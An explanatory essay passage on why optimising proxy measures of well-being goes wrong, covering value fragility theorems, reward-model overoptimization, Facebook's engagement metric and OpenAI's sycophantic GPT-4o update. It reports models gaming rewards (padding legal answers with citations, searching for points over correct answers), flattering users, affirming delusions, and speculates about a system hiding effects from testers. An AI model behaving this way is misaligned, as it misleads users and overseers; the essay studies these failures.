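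Whether the condition holds depends on what the objective leaves out. If it leaves out love, Actual Balance implies that a world with as little love as possible would be worse than the present one, however happy and meaningful people's lives were. Hedonists would deny this, but many others would accept it. If the objective leaves out stamp collecting, the condition clearly fails, because a world without stamp collecting or cancer would be better than this one. The condition is also harder to satisfy if the present is bad. Someone in constant agony might reasonably choose a painless life without love.

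Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell have a more hopeful result about objectives that people keep updating. Suppose the objective always contains the two attributes in which a unit of resources currently adds the most and the least true value, and the system leaves everything else alone. The system will then move resources from where they do the least good to where they do the most, and true value will approach its maximum if Compactness holds. Neth replies that to update the objective this way, people would have to measure every attribute and know how much each one matters, and if they could do that, they would not have needed an incomplete objective. Stopping the system when things start to get worse requires less knowledge, but people may notice the decline too late.

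Neth sees a dilemma for anyone who wants to make decisions by maximising something. Nobody can write down an objective broad enough that it might capture everything that matters, but a narrow one that they can write down will do harm if a system maximises it for long enough. Making the system's choices consistent doesn't solve the problem, since it could consistently pursue something terrible.

All these results describe where the system ends up, not how fast it gets there. A narrow objective may do a lot of good in the meantime, as the first step in the table shows.

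### One misjudged state

Leaving out beauty altogether is a fairly large mistake. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) ask whether a system would be safe if its objective had to agree very closely with human values. In their model, researchers deploy a system only if its objective passes a test of this agreement. They call an objective *catastrophic* if the expected true value of the outcome approaches the lowest possible level as the deployed system becomes more and more powerful, whatever optimisation method it uses.

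The simplest version has a finite number of states, which people and the system each score from 0 to 1. The test allows them to disagree about a certain share of the states. If people give no state a 1, one disagreement can be enough to cause a catastrophe, because the system's objective might give a 1 to the worst state.

Cross and colleagues describe a system that controls two railway switches as two trains approach a junction. People score the four possible settings 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, with 0 for the setting that makes the trains crash. The system's objective matches the first three scores but gives the crash 1, so maximising it causes the crash. A junction with 20 switches would have more than a million settings, and an objective could match people's scores for 99.9999% of them and still lead to the worst crash.

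People who are easier to please are safer from a flawed objective. If they would give several states a perfect score, and their scores take at least three different values, an objective is catastrophic only if it misjudges all of those states and at least one other. A smaller error could still do harm, because an objective that gave a perfect score to both the best setting and the crash would not favour either.

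In the paper's second version, states vary continuously, like the positions of atoms in a box. The test allows the objective's scores to differ from people's slightly in any state but by a large amount only rarely. For example, it might allow a difference of more than 0.01 in fewer than one in a million randomly chosen states. Cross and colleagues prove that this test, and any stricter test of the same kind, will let some catastrophic objective through.

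One such objective takes people's own scores and adds a narrow spike, reaching the top of the scale, at the worst state. A few other adjustments make the spike the only highest point. A random test will almost never hit a narrow enough spike, but a sufficiently powerful maximiser will find it. Testing the worst state itself would rule out this spike, but other objectives would still pass and lead to outcomes almost as bad.

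### Everything included at the wrong rate

In the third version, the system's objective includes every attribute that people care about and rises whenever any of them rises. It differs from human values only in how much of one attribute it would give up for another, which depends on the weights that the last section left unsettled.

Such an objective rules out some waste, because the system will end up at or near the *Pareto frontier*, the set of states where no attribute can rise unless another falls. However, Cross and colleagues prove that for every state on the frontier, some objective of this kind leads there. If people think any of those states is terrible, an objective that includes everything they care about could still produce it. In their example, the objective of a restaurant's system includes both the number of meals served and customers' satisfaction. Depending on how the objective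 trades them off, the system may buy the cheapest ingredients and serve as many meals as possible to customers who hate the food.

In Neth's example, the frontier runs from all happiness to all beauty, and the worst points on it are the two ends. Wrong weights can therefore do as much harm as leaving beauty out, but no more. To see how wrong the weights have to be to do that much harm, suppose the objective multiplies happiness by a weight before adding beauty.

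| Weight on happiness | Happiness | Beauty | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| 2 | 3.74 | 2.74 | 6.47 |
| 10 | 4.18 | 0.86 | 5.05 |
| 20 | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

Giving happiness twice its proper weight loses less than 3% of the true value. The system gives up all the beauty only when the weight is about 19 or more.

The error does less damage in this example because happiness becomes harder to produce as the system makes more of it. Suppose instead that the system has ten points to divide between happiness and love, and neither can fall below 1. True value is the product of the two scores, so an even split is best and gives 25. If the objective adds the scores and gives happiness just 1% more weight than love, the system will choose 9 points of happiness and 1 of love, for a true value of 9. The objective's exchange rate between happiness and love is almost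 exactly right near the even split, but it becomes wrong as love grows scarce because it stays fixed. Fixed weights for the parts of flourishing, like those that Ruan and colleagues suggest, could cause the same error.

Wrong weights lead to the worst available state only if that state is on the frontier. Cross and colleagues think this requires an unusual set of options, though complete safety from wrong weights does too.

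### Treating means as ends

Another small mistake is to reward something people want only because it leads to something else. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes a woman, Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she likes vegetables, an assistant should cook them more often. If she dislikes them and eats them only for her health, the assistant should look for a healthier ice cream.

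This confusion can be ruinous, even though an assistant that values vegetables will at least help Alice stay healthy. Marklund and colleagues show this using a world with three states. The first is an ordinary state worth 0, where the system has to wait a long time before it can leave. The second is an unpleasant step worth −1. The third is the goal, which is worth a great deal, but afterwards the system has to return to the ordinary state and wait again.

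Suppose the wait lasts 100 turns on average and the goal is worth 1,000 points. A system that keeps repeating the cycle earns about 9.8 points a turn. Suppose the objective is correct except that it gives the unpleasant step 50 points, because that step leads to the goal. Staying at the step then scores 50 a turn, while repeating the cycle scores only about 10.3, so the system stays at the step forever. The true value of doing so is −1 a turn, the lowest possible average.

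Marklund and colleagues prove that even a slight confusion of this kind has the same effect if the goal is valuable enough and the wait long enough. They model the objective as a mixture of what each state is worth in itself and what it is worth as a route to later states. For any fixed share of the second component, however small, there is a version of the three-state world in which the system stays at the unpleasant step.

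The theorem covers only this three-state world, but Marklund and colleagues expect the same problem wherever a system cannot reach the most valuable states often and can easily repeat or prolong a step towards them that is bad in itself. They imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder. In part of the treatment, patients resist washing their hands, at first for a minute and then for longer. An objective learned from good therapists' choices might reward each short period of resistance. A patient who recovers stops coming, so the AI would score more by repeating the first exercise forever. A provider would probably notice and correct this fault, but the AI might then find another early step to repeat.

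Measures of well-being often mix means with ends. VanderWeele's list of domains, for example, includes financial stability. It is sensible to ask about this in a survey, but a maximiser would treat money as worth having even when it no longer helped anyone.

### How likely are the bad cases?

Cross and colleagues prove that catastrophic objectives exist, but not that anyone is likely to build one. They acknowledge that the objective with a spike at the worst state is not very natural, and that most natural objectives that pass a strict test will probably be close to human values. To calculate the risk, we would need to know how likely training is to produce each possible objective, which their model leaves out.

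Machine learning systems seem to favour simple patterns. This makes spikes less likely, because human values with one arbitrary exception added are more complicated than human values alone. But it also makes omissions more likely, because human values without boredom are simpler than human values with it. Cross and colleagues add that how simple an objective is depends on the language used to describe it, so a general preference for simplicity is not enough to determine how likely each error is.

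Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem covers every objective that leaves something out, so the objection that it shows only what is possible does not apply. But real objectives may not leave things out completely. An objective learned from millions of human judgements may give some weight to nearly everything people mention, and then the size of the errors matters.

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace, a researcher on AI risk, lists the assumption that small differences in values are fatal as one of the weak points in the case for catastrophe. Carlsmith reports her observation that Yudkowsky's examples are rather special kinds of small difference. Removing boredom or consciousness is a small change to a list of values, but it removes all of something important. The happiness and beauty example supports her. Counting beauty at half its proper weight loses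 less than 3% of the best possible value, whereas not counting it at all loses 36%. The example with ten points to divide supports Yudkowsky, since a tiny error in the weights there lost nearly two-thirds of the value. Which example is the better guide depends on whether producing more of a good takes steeply more resources, and nobody knows how much happiness would take for a system that could design minds.

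In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) argue that existing work already answers Grace's objections, or that they disappear if the argument is stated slightly differently. They also argue that current alignment methods are probably not good enough to prevent a catastrophe. That could be true even if values are not fragile, since a system's objective might be far from correct, not just slightly wrong.

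Fragility matters less if the system is not a maximiser. *Cruxes in Katja Grace's Counterarguments* suggests that whether a system becomes one depends on how it is developed. A system that repeatedly rewrites itself will probably become a consistent maximiser. If many systems build their successors in a competitive economy, customers may prefer trustworthy and reliable systems that pursue goals less single-mindedly. Cross and colleagues favour designs that limit how hard a system optimises, such as *quantilizers*, which choose from a range of good options instead of always taking the best.

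### Fragility between people

Carlsmith points out that the statistical argument for fragility applies to people as well as machines. If maximising slightly wrong values leads to a worthless universe, it should do so whether the values belong to an AI or to another person.

People's values differ from one another by more than slight errors. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with a universe of endlessly repeated bliss, or with experience machines for everyone. On Yudkowsky's view, these friends would destroy nearly everything of value if they got what they wanted. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, have much in common with negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering. Yet at the extreme, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians would leave it empty. Even two hedonists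 with slightly different ideas of the best pleasure might each find the other's universe worthless.

The same reasoning applies to one person over time. Reading a book or falling in love can change what someone values, so a person who took the argument to its limit would trust nobody with the future except their present self. Carlsmith does not accept this conclusion, but uses it to show that anyone who believes in fragility needs to explain where it stops.

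One explanation would be that people's values converge when they think carefully enough. In that case, Yudkowsky and the friends who want endless bliss might eventually agree about boredom. People do have similar bodies, brains and upbringings, which an AI doesn't share. But Carlsmith calls convergence a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Many people also want things mainly for themselves and their families, and further thought may not change that.

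Values may also be less fragile than the argument suggests. Carlsmith thinks that a great many people, given complete power over the future, would do much better than a machine that maximised only paperclips. If he is right, values do not have to match exactly for the future to be good, and how close an AI's values would have to be is an open question. He suggests that differences between people could provide clues.

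These clues are limited, because people have always had to live with others who could resist them. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values* quotes Grace's remark that maximising many kinds of goal quickly creates an interest in controlling everything. A person with ordinary values and a very powerful maximiser might therefore be dangerous to people whose values were only slightly different. Nobody has ever had that much power, so we have not seen how much two decent people's ideal worlds would differ.

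## What happened when systems were given such measures

Researchers have tested how far a system can optimise a real proxy before the results get worse, and a few companies have found out by accident.

### A stand-in for human judgement

To train a chatbot on people's preferences, a developer shows people pairs of answers, asks which they prefer, and trains a second model, called a *reward model*, to predict their choices. The reward model can then score any answer, and the developer trains the chatbot to write answers that score highly. Because the reward model only approximates people's preferences, training the chatbot for higher scores may at some point produce answers that people like less.

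Finding that point directly would take a huge number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model in place of people. The model had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and they treated its scores as the truth. They used this "gold" model to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to predict its choices. They then optimised a chatbot's answers for a smaller model's score and tracked how the gold score changed.

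They optimised in two ways. In *best-of-n sampling*, the chatbot writes n answers to each question and keeps the one that the smaller model scores highest, so the chatbot doesn't change. In *reinforcement learning*, training alters the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. With both methods, the smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

Simple formulas fit the gold score well. Let d measure how far the answers have moved from those the chatbot gave at the start (it is the square root of a standard statistical distance, the KL divergence). The gold score, counted from zero at the start, is

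- d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

where α and β are numbers that depend on the reward model. The α part is the early gain, and the β part is the damage that eventually overtakes it. Under the first formula, the gold score is back where it started at twice the distance of its peak. Under the second, it gets there at about 2.7 times the distance. Anyone who optimises further ends up with worse answers than if they had left the chatbot alone. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers per question, and it then accurately predicted the results for up to 60,000.

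If the smaller model's errors were only well-behaved random noise, the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy score but would never fall. Gao and colleagues mostly blame the fall on answers unlike any that the reward model saw in training. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

The gold score climbed higher when the reward model was larger or trained on more comparisons. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Using a larger chatbot did not make the problem worse, since the gold score peaked at nearly the same distance for a chatbot with 6 billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion. This is mildly reassuring if you expect more capable systems to do more damage with the same proxy, but the researchers tried only two sizes. They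 also think neither chatbot could deliberately manipulate the reward model, and warn that their formulas may not hold for systems that can.

The experiment leaves out a further gap, between what people choose and what they want. The gold model's preferences are correct by definition, but a person may choose an answer that only looks good.

The rising half of the curve is the reason developers use reward models at all. In 2022 OpenAI trained a language model with 1.3 billion parameters this way, and people preferred its answers to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. The training had optimised for something close to this preference, so the result is not independent proof that the answers were better. But a model that follows instructions is plainly more useful than one that ignores them, even if it is much smaller.

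### Later experiments

The rise and fall also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao's formula for reinforcement learning also fits well for methods that train a chatbot directly on people's choices, with GPT-4 judging the results. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes the pattern as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes. It can appear before a model has gone through its training data once.

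Some newer experiments use questions with known answers, so they don't need a gold model. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model on legal reasoning with an imperfect reward and tested it early in training on 84 questions it had not seen.

| Training step | Proxy reward | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | −0.350 | 50.0% |
| 30 | −0.342 | 44.0% |
| 45 | −0.088 | 33.3% |

In a larger test of 320 questions, the trained model got 141 wrong that it had got right before training, and only 4 right that it had previously got wrong. Its answers were also 86 words longer on average, with more citations and more legal jargon. A score for how lawyerly they looked rose from 0.84 to 0.98, apparently out of 1.

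*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a failure caused by combining several goods into one score. The developers were training a model to look things up and answer questions. The model could earn points for searching, citing sources and using the right format even when its answer was wrong. It learned to search a lot and produce tidy, well-referenced answers, and its reward held at about 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. Doubling the maximum length of its output did not help, and the developers concluded that the problem was how the reward was put together. Adding the points together had encouraged the model to collect them wherever that was easiest. One possible remedy is to count each requirement only up to a threshold, so that more searching cannot make up for wrong answers. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) develops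 a mathematical theory of training on many such requirements.

A flawed reward does not always cause harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that scores every answer too high by the same amount. It still ranks the answers correctly, so choosing the highest-scoring one does no harm. The same review describes work by Khalaf and colleagues (2025) in which, as optimisation increases, true quality may rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. The outcome depends on whether the proxy's errors favour the kinds of answer that optimisation is likely to find. In the legal experiment, the errors did favour such answers, because adding a citation is easier than getting the law right.

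### Facebook's points for meaningful interaction

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced a change to the News Feed, the stream of posts where people spend most of their time on the site. The change was meant to help people interact with friends and family. Zuckerberg cited research suggesting that such interaction was better for their well-being than passively watching videos, and he expected the change to reduce the time they spent on Facebook. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal investigation based on internal documents, found a second motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using the site.

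Facebook called the new objective "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. The company assigned a number of points to each response to a post and arranged the News Feed to produce as many points as possible.

| Response to a post | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, reshare without text, or reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

Facebook then multiplied the points by a number that depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, which also draws on leaked documents, gives a slightly different range for comments, from 15 to 30 points depending partly on length.

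Facebook set these weights quickly. A CNN report carried by the Californian television station KEYT quotes an internal note from December 2017 in which an employee asked how rigorous research could determine the relative weights of likes and comments "in a little over one month". A Facebook spokeswoman told CNN that the change was based on a significant amount of research and that the company had tested several versions. According to Nieman Lab (2021), reactions earned five times as many points as likes because Facebook took them as a sign that a post had made a greater emotional impression. But the "angry" emoji earned the same five points as "love".

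One of the posts that did well was BuzzFeed's "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". It drew 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. If Facebook had counted every comment as significant, the comments would have earned the post 480,000 points before any multiplier, the same as 480,000 likes would have. BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook that divisive posts like this one went viral while articles about animals and self-care struggled. He had a commercial interest, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of 2018, but Facebook's data scientists took up his complaint.

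Their research supported him. In surveys in summer 2018, many users said their feeds had got worse. Other researchers found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. A staff member had warned early on that favouring controversial posts might let in more spam and abuse. *Five Points for Anger, One for a ‘Like’*, Machine Learning Times' extract from a Washington Post article, reports that data scientists confirmed in 2019 that posts attracting angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. One Polish political party's social media team estimated that the change had led it to shift from 50% negative posts to 80%. Spanish parties told Facebook's researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement.

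The new objective did some good. People spent less time on Facebook, as Zuckerberg had predicted, and the decline in comments slowed. Posts from people close to the user were more trustworthy than posts from distant acquaintances, and users found them more meaningful. So the part of the formula that took account of who was interacting seems to have worked, while the damage came from the part that counted reshares and comments.

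Facebook had measured the wrong thing, because a furious comment can be as long as an affectionate one. Publishers and political parties then gamed the measure, and some European parties said they had shifted their policies to suit it. There is less evidence that it changed ordinary users. Facebook's spokesman replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the company existed. The documents are much better evidence of what the formula rewarded than of how it affected politics. They cannot refute his argument, because they do not compare countries that had the new formula with countries that did not.

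Facebook took years to correct the measure. It had been favouring posts that people further down a chain of reshares were likely to comment on or share. In spring 2020 it stopped doing this for posts about health and civic matters, after early tests had shown that the change reduced the spread of false content. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, proposed doing the same for other subjects. She reported that Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea, but that "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". MSI was the measure that the change was meant to correct.

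By September 2020 Facebook had also reduced the points for reactions. Input's *Facebook weighed emoji reactions much heavier than a 'Like'* reports that an angry reaction now counted for nothing, and "love" and "sad" each counted as two likes, after Facebook found that users disliked the posts that the old weights favoured. In this case, asking people what they thought of the results helped to correct a measure based on what they clicked.

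Facebook's ranking system could only rearrange posts that people had written, so it depended on publishers and politicians for angry posts, whereas a chatbot writes its own text.

### The update that flattered its users

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The company trains its models with several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside ChatGPT's answers, and also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

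*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, describes how OpenAI chose between many candidate versions of ChatGPT. The company gave a handful of the best to some of its users and compared the results. Users preferred the answers from a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone then tried HH and reported that it felt off, because it was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI's launch checks included no test for sycophancy, and the other figures looked good, so the company released HH to everyone by 25 April.

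Users started complaining immediately. When one jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI found more serious faults, including that the model fuelled people's anger and urged them to act impulsively. Late on the Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, and on the Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

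A thumbs-up records whether someone likes an answer at the time, which is the wrong thing to measure if the aim is to help them. Flattery earns a thumbs-up more easily than good advice does, so training favoured flattery without anyone having to intend it. The trial with users could not expose the problem because it also measured how much they liked the answers. The people who noticed something wrong had only their own impressions as evidence against the trial's results.

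OpenAI's account also fits the danger of wrong weights better than the danger of leaving something out. OpenAI still rewarded accuracy and safety, and the new signal was often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But the balance between the signals had changed, and OpenAI discovered how much that mattered only after release.

It is harder to establish whether the flattery changed people. The three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues suggests that flattering chatbots can make people slightly less satisfied with human company. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These cases don't show how many of the crises would have happened anyway, and HH was available for only a few days, so it cannot explain most of them. But the version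 that replaced HH was not much better. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and the replacement was one of them.

OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its launch process. It promised to let behavioural problems block a launch even when the metrics looked good, to take hands-on testing more seriously, and to let some users try models early in return for direct feedback. An earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company would also revise its use of feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". That should reduce the reward for empty compliments, which people may tire of. It is less likely to protect someone whose chatbot has convinced them that they are a genius, since they could stay satisfied for a long time.

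Both companies could correct their mistakes because people noticed them and neither system resisted correction. A system that could anticipate complaints might flatter only the users who would not complain, or hide the effect from its testers. These two cases don't show whether a more powerful system would do this, because neither system was able to try.

### What OpenAI says it optimises for

Just over three months after the update, OpenAI published *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), which tells users that the company does not measure success by time spent or clicks, and cares more about "whether you leave the product having done what you came for". It adds that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. The company also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as a sign that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to.

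The first of these aims is a better measure than the thumbs-up, though harder to record. The second is one of the measures on which HH had done well. People return to both a good doctor's website and a slot machine, so counting visits is not enough to tell them apart.

The two aims soon conflicted. GPT-5, which OpenAI released that August, flattered people less, and some users complained that it was cold and that they had lost a friend. OpenAI restored paying users' access to GPT-4o. In October, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. SlashGear's *4 Big Changes Coming To ChatGPT In 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, when only 0.1% of users still chose it.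 OpenAI also announced an advertising trial. It promised that advertisers would not influence ChatGPT's answers, but a company that sells advertising usually earns more when people stay longer.

In October 2026 OpenAI published its first report on how teenagers use ChatGPT. They averaged less than 15 minutes a day, and fewer than 2% chatted for more than three hours without stopping. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*, OpenAI also reported that in nearly half of the conversations where a reminder to take a break appeared, the teenager took one or left within five minutes. It is hard to tell whether the reminders worked without knowing how many would have left anyway.

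A minority can be seriously harmed even when averages are low. In a sample of conversations after GPT-5's release, OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, which would be about 560,000 people. Engadget's *Joint studies from OpenAI and MIT found links between loneliness and ChatGPT* reports that an earlier OpenAI study of nearly 40 million interactions likewise found that only a small group of heavy users often had emotional conversations.

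In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion and to limit teenagers' use of Facebook and Instagram, to settle claims that it had designed the platforms to addict children. The limit is a blunter remedy, but it does not require anyone to define well-being.

### Whether the products match

OpenAI says that GPT-5 reduced sycophancy by more than two-thirds from the previous model. Outside researchers have also found large improvements. In April 2026 psychologists and psychiatrists at the City University of New York and King's College London reported how five models responded to "Lee", a simulated user who comes to believe the world is a computer simulation. Futurism's *Certain Chatbots Vastly Worse For AI Psychosis, Study Finds* explains that they tested each model at the start of a conversation, partway through and after a long history. GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro were high-risk,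 while Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 were low-risk. IBTimes UK's *Grok Told Delusional User Suicide Was 'Readiness'* quotes the researchers as saying that GPT-5.2 had "effectively reversed" GPT-4o's safety profile, even in longer conversations.

Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, published a much larger test in August 2026. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations between people in crisis and 77 versions of models released over roughly the previous two years. To make the simulated users more realistic, Transluce used anonymised information from OpenAI and Anthropic about real conversations. Newer models responded much better to people in obvious crisis, but still sometimes struggled when suicide came up in fiction or role play.

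OpenAI consulted 170 mental health professionals in 2025 and more than 80 since, and used their advice to write tests of whether a model recognises distress and encourages people to seek human help. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports that in OpenAI's own simulations of long conversations about self-harm, newer models followed its safety policies in about 99% of responses, compared with 86% for an earlier model. These results are evidence that optimising for a measure connected with well-being can help. Experts can write a fairly good test for how a chatbot should treat someone in danger because they largely agree about what it should do, but they agree much less about what it should do for someone wondering whether to leave a dull marriage.

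Independent tests of the teenagers' version have been less favourable. Common Sense Media, a non-profit, set up more than a dozen accounts and found that ChatGPT often alerted parents late, or not at all, when a teenager discussed suicide, self-harm or an eating disorder. OpenAI replied that much of the testing may have finished before the parental controls were fully active. Common Sense Media answered that some of the accounts had been linked for long enough and still produced no timely alerts.

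Improvements may also wear off within a conversation. Luthra (2026), in *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, tried to stop models agreeing with a simulated user's delusions. Telling a model to be honest made it challenge the delusions, but within a few turns it was agreeing again. The same model criticised the same claims correctly when Luthra presented them outside the conversation, so the failure was not due to missing knowledge. His samples were small, and he ran most of the tests on a single model, Claude Haiku 5.5.

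All these tests examine what a chatbot writes, mostly to simulated people in distress. To find out whether ordinary users accomplish what they came to do, and are better off for it, researchers would have to follow real people and compare them with others who didn't use a chatbot. Ruan and colleagues find relatively little research of that kind.

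## Learning the definition from people

Facebook and OpenAI both optimised for what people chose, such as commenting on a post or giving an answer a thumbs-up. A more careful system would treat choices as evidence of what people value, and allow for mistakes. If a smoker keeps buying both cigarettes and courses to help her quit, the system should work out which purchase reflects what she really wants. Nobody would then have to define happiness, love or meaning, because the system would learn from people how much each matters to them.

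### Inferring values from behaviour

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward and the system finds behaviour that earns it. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, the system observes someone's behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it.

To do this, the system has to assume something about how well people pursue what they want. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the most common assumption, *Boltzmann rationality*, which is that people usually choose the better option but sometimes choose a worse one. The probability that someone makes choice c is proportional to exp(β × U(c)), where U(c) is how much they expect to value the result and β is how reliably they choose the better option. If β is 0, they choose at random, and the higher it is, the more often they choose the best option.

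Suppose Daniel spends 73% of his evenings at the office and the rest at home with his children. Two explanations fit that percentage equally well. He may value an evening at the office one point more than an evening at home, with a β of 1, or he may value an evening at home one point more, with a β of −1, which means that he tends to choose what he values less.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that the problem is general. It describes a person as a reward R, which is what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions and includes all the person's errors of reasoning. The system sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R). For any behaviour and any reward, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward. Watching Daniel for longer would not help, because the proof assumes that the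 system already knows what he would do in every situation.

Some of the explanations that fit Daniel's behaviour are absurd:

- He wants nothing, and would act the same way whatever he wanted.
- At every moment he wants to do exactly what he is doing, so he never makes a mistake.
- At every moment he wants to do anything except what he is doing, so he always makes the worst possible choice.

Scientists usually reject absurd explanations by preferring simple ones, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't work here. Anyone who can describe Daniel's behaviour needs only a few more words to state any of the three explanations above. A sensible explanation has to be longer, because it must also specify how large each of his errors is. In one experiment, for example, people changed how much they would pay for things after thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers,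 and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person's reasoning would have to include such details. Even if someone found a sensible explanation, reversing both the wants and the planner would give another that is just as simple and fits just as well.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove mathematically that the absurd explanations are close to the simplest possible, provided that simplicity is measured in a reasonable programming language. They conjecture that every sensible explanation is more complicated, partly on the grounds that people have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple formula for separating wants from mistakes.

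### What the system has to assume

Daniel's friends might well agree that he loves his children and is bad at leaving work. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people who make such judgements share *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. Behaviour alone does not reveal these assumptions, so a system would have to get them some other way.

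A designer could give the system a list of errors that people are known to make. If the list included a tendency to overvalue whatever is most immediate, the system might infer that Daniel cares most about his family but gives in to each evening's deadline. Researchers have built systems that estimate this kind of short-sightedness and a person's preferences together. But the system may draw false conclusions if the list leaves out an important error, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out. Other researchers let the system learn people's errors from data, starting by assuming that people are nearly rational. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour *resource-rational* models, which treat many errors as sensible shortcuts for people with limited time and attention.

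It would also help to know how a person reached a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob is betting as if he has a stronger one. She calls his bet. She may want to win his money and think, judging by her cards, that she probably will. Or she may want to seduce him by letting him win and think, judging by his confidence, that he will. Her call is consistent with either goal, though the two are opposites. If Alice were a program, we could check whether its code used the cards or Bob's behaviour, provided we knew that the variable called "cards" really stood for the cards. Nobody can yet label the parts of a human brain that way.

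Daniel could tell the system what he wants. This is probably the most useful evidence, but speech is behaviour too, so the system has to assume that he means what he says and knows what he wants. Assumptions like these are much easier to write than a definition of love, but someone still has to choose them, and people from different cultures might choose differently. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour.

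### What language models have picked up

Language models learn from a huge amount of text in which people describe, excuse and criticise each other, so they pick up many of the assumptions that inverse reinforcement learning lacks. A chatbot told about Daniel probably wouldn't suggest that he is trying to avoid what he values most.

Matthew Barnett, a researcher who writes about AI forecasting, argues in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that this should make people more optimistic. His post challenges Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who had long said that human values would be hard to specify. Barnett distinguishes understanding human values from making them available for others to use. A system that only understood them might lie about them or refuse to answer. But people can ask GPT-4 whether an outcome is good,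 and he thinks its answers are nearly as reliable as an average person's. If so, a later model could serve as the function that Bostrom's programmer could not write.

Barnett also rejects the idea that an average person's judgement is too low a standard. In one essay, Yudkowsky imagined someone wishing for their mother to be far from the centre of a burning building, and a genie granting the wish by throwing her out. He wrote that the wisher's own brain contains every judgement needed to state the wish properly. Barnett takes this to mean that a system with ordinary human judgement would have solved the problem.

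He does not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values, and most of the replies are about the difference between understanding those values and caring about them. Yudkowsky answered that since 1996 he has never thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people will approve of. He thinks the hard part is getting a system to want the right things, and that the complexity of human values matters because a complicated goal is harder to build into a system than a simple one.

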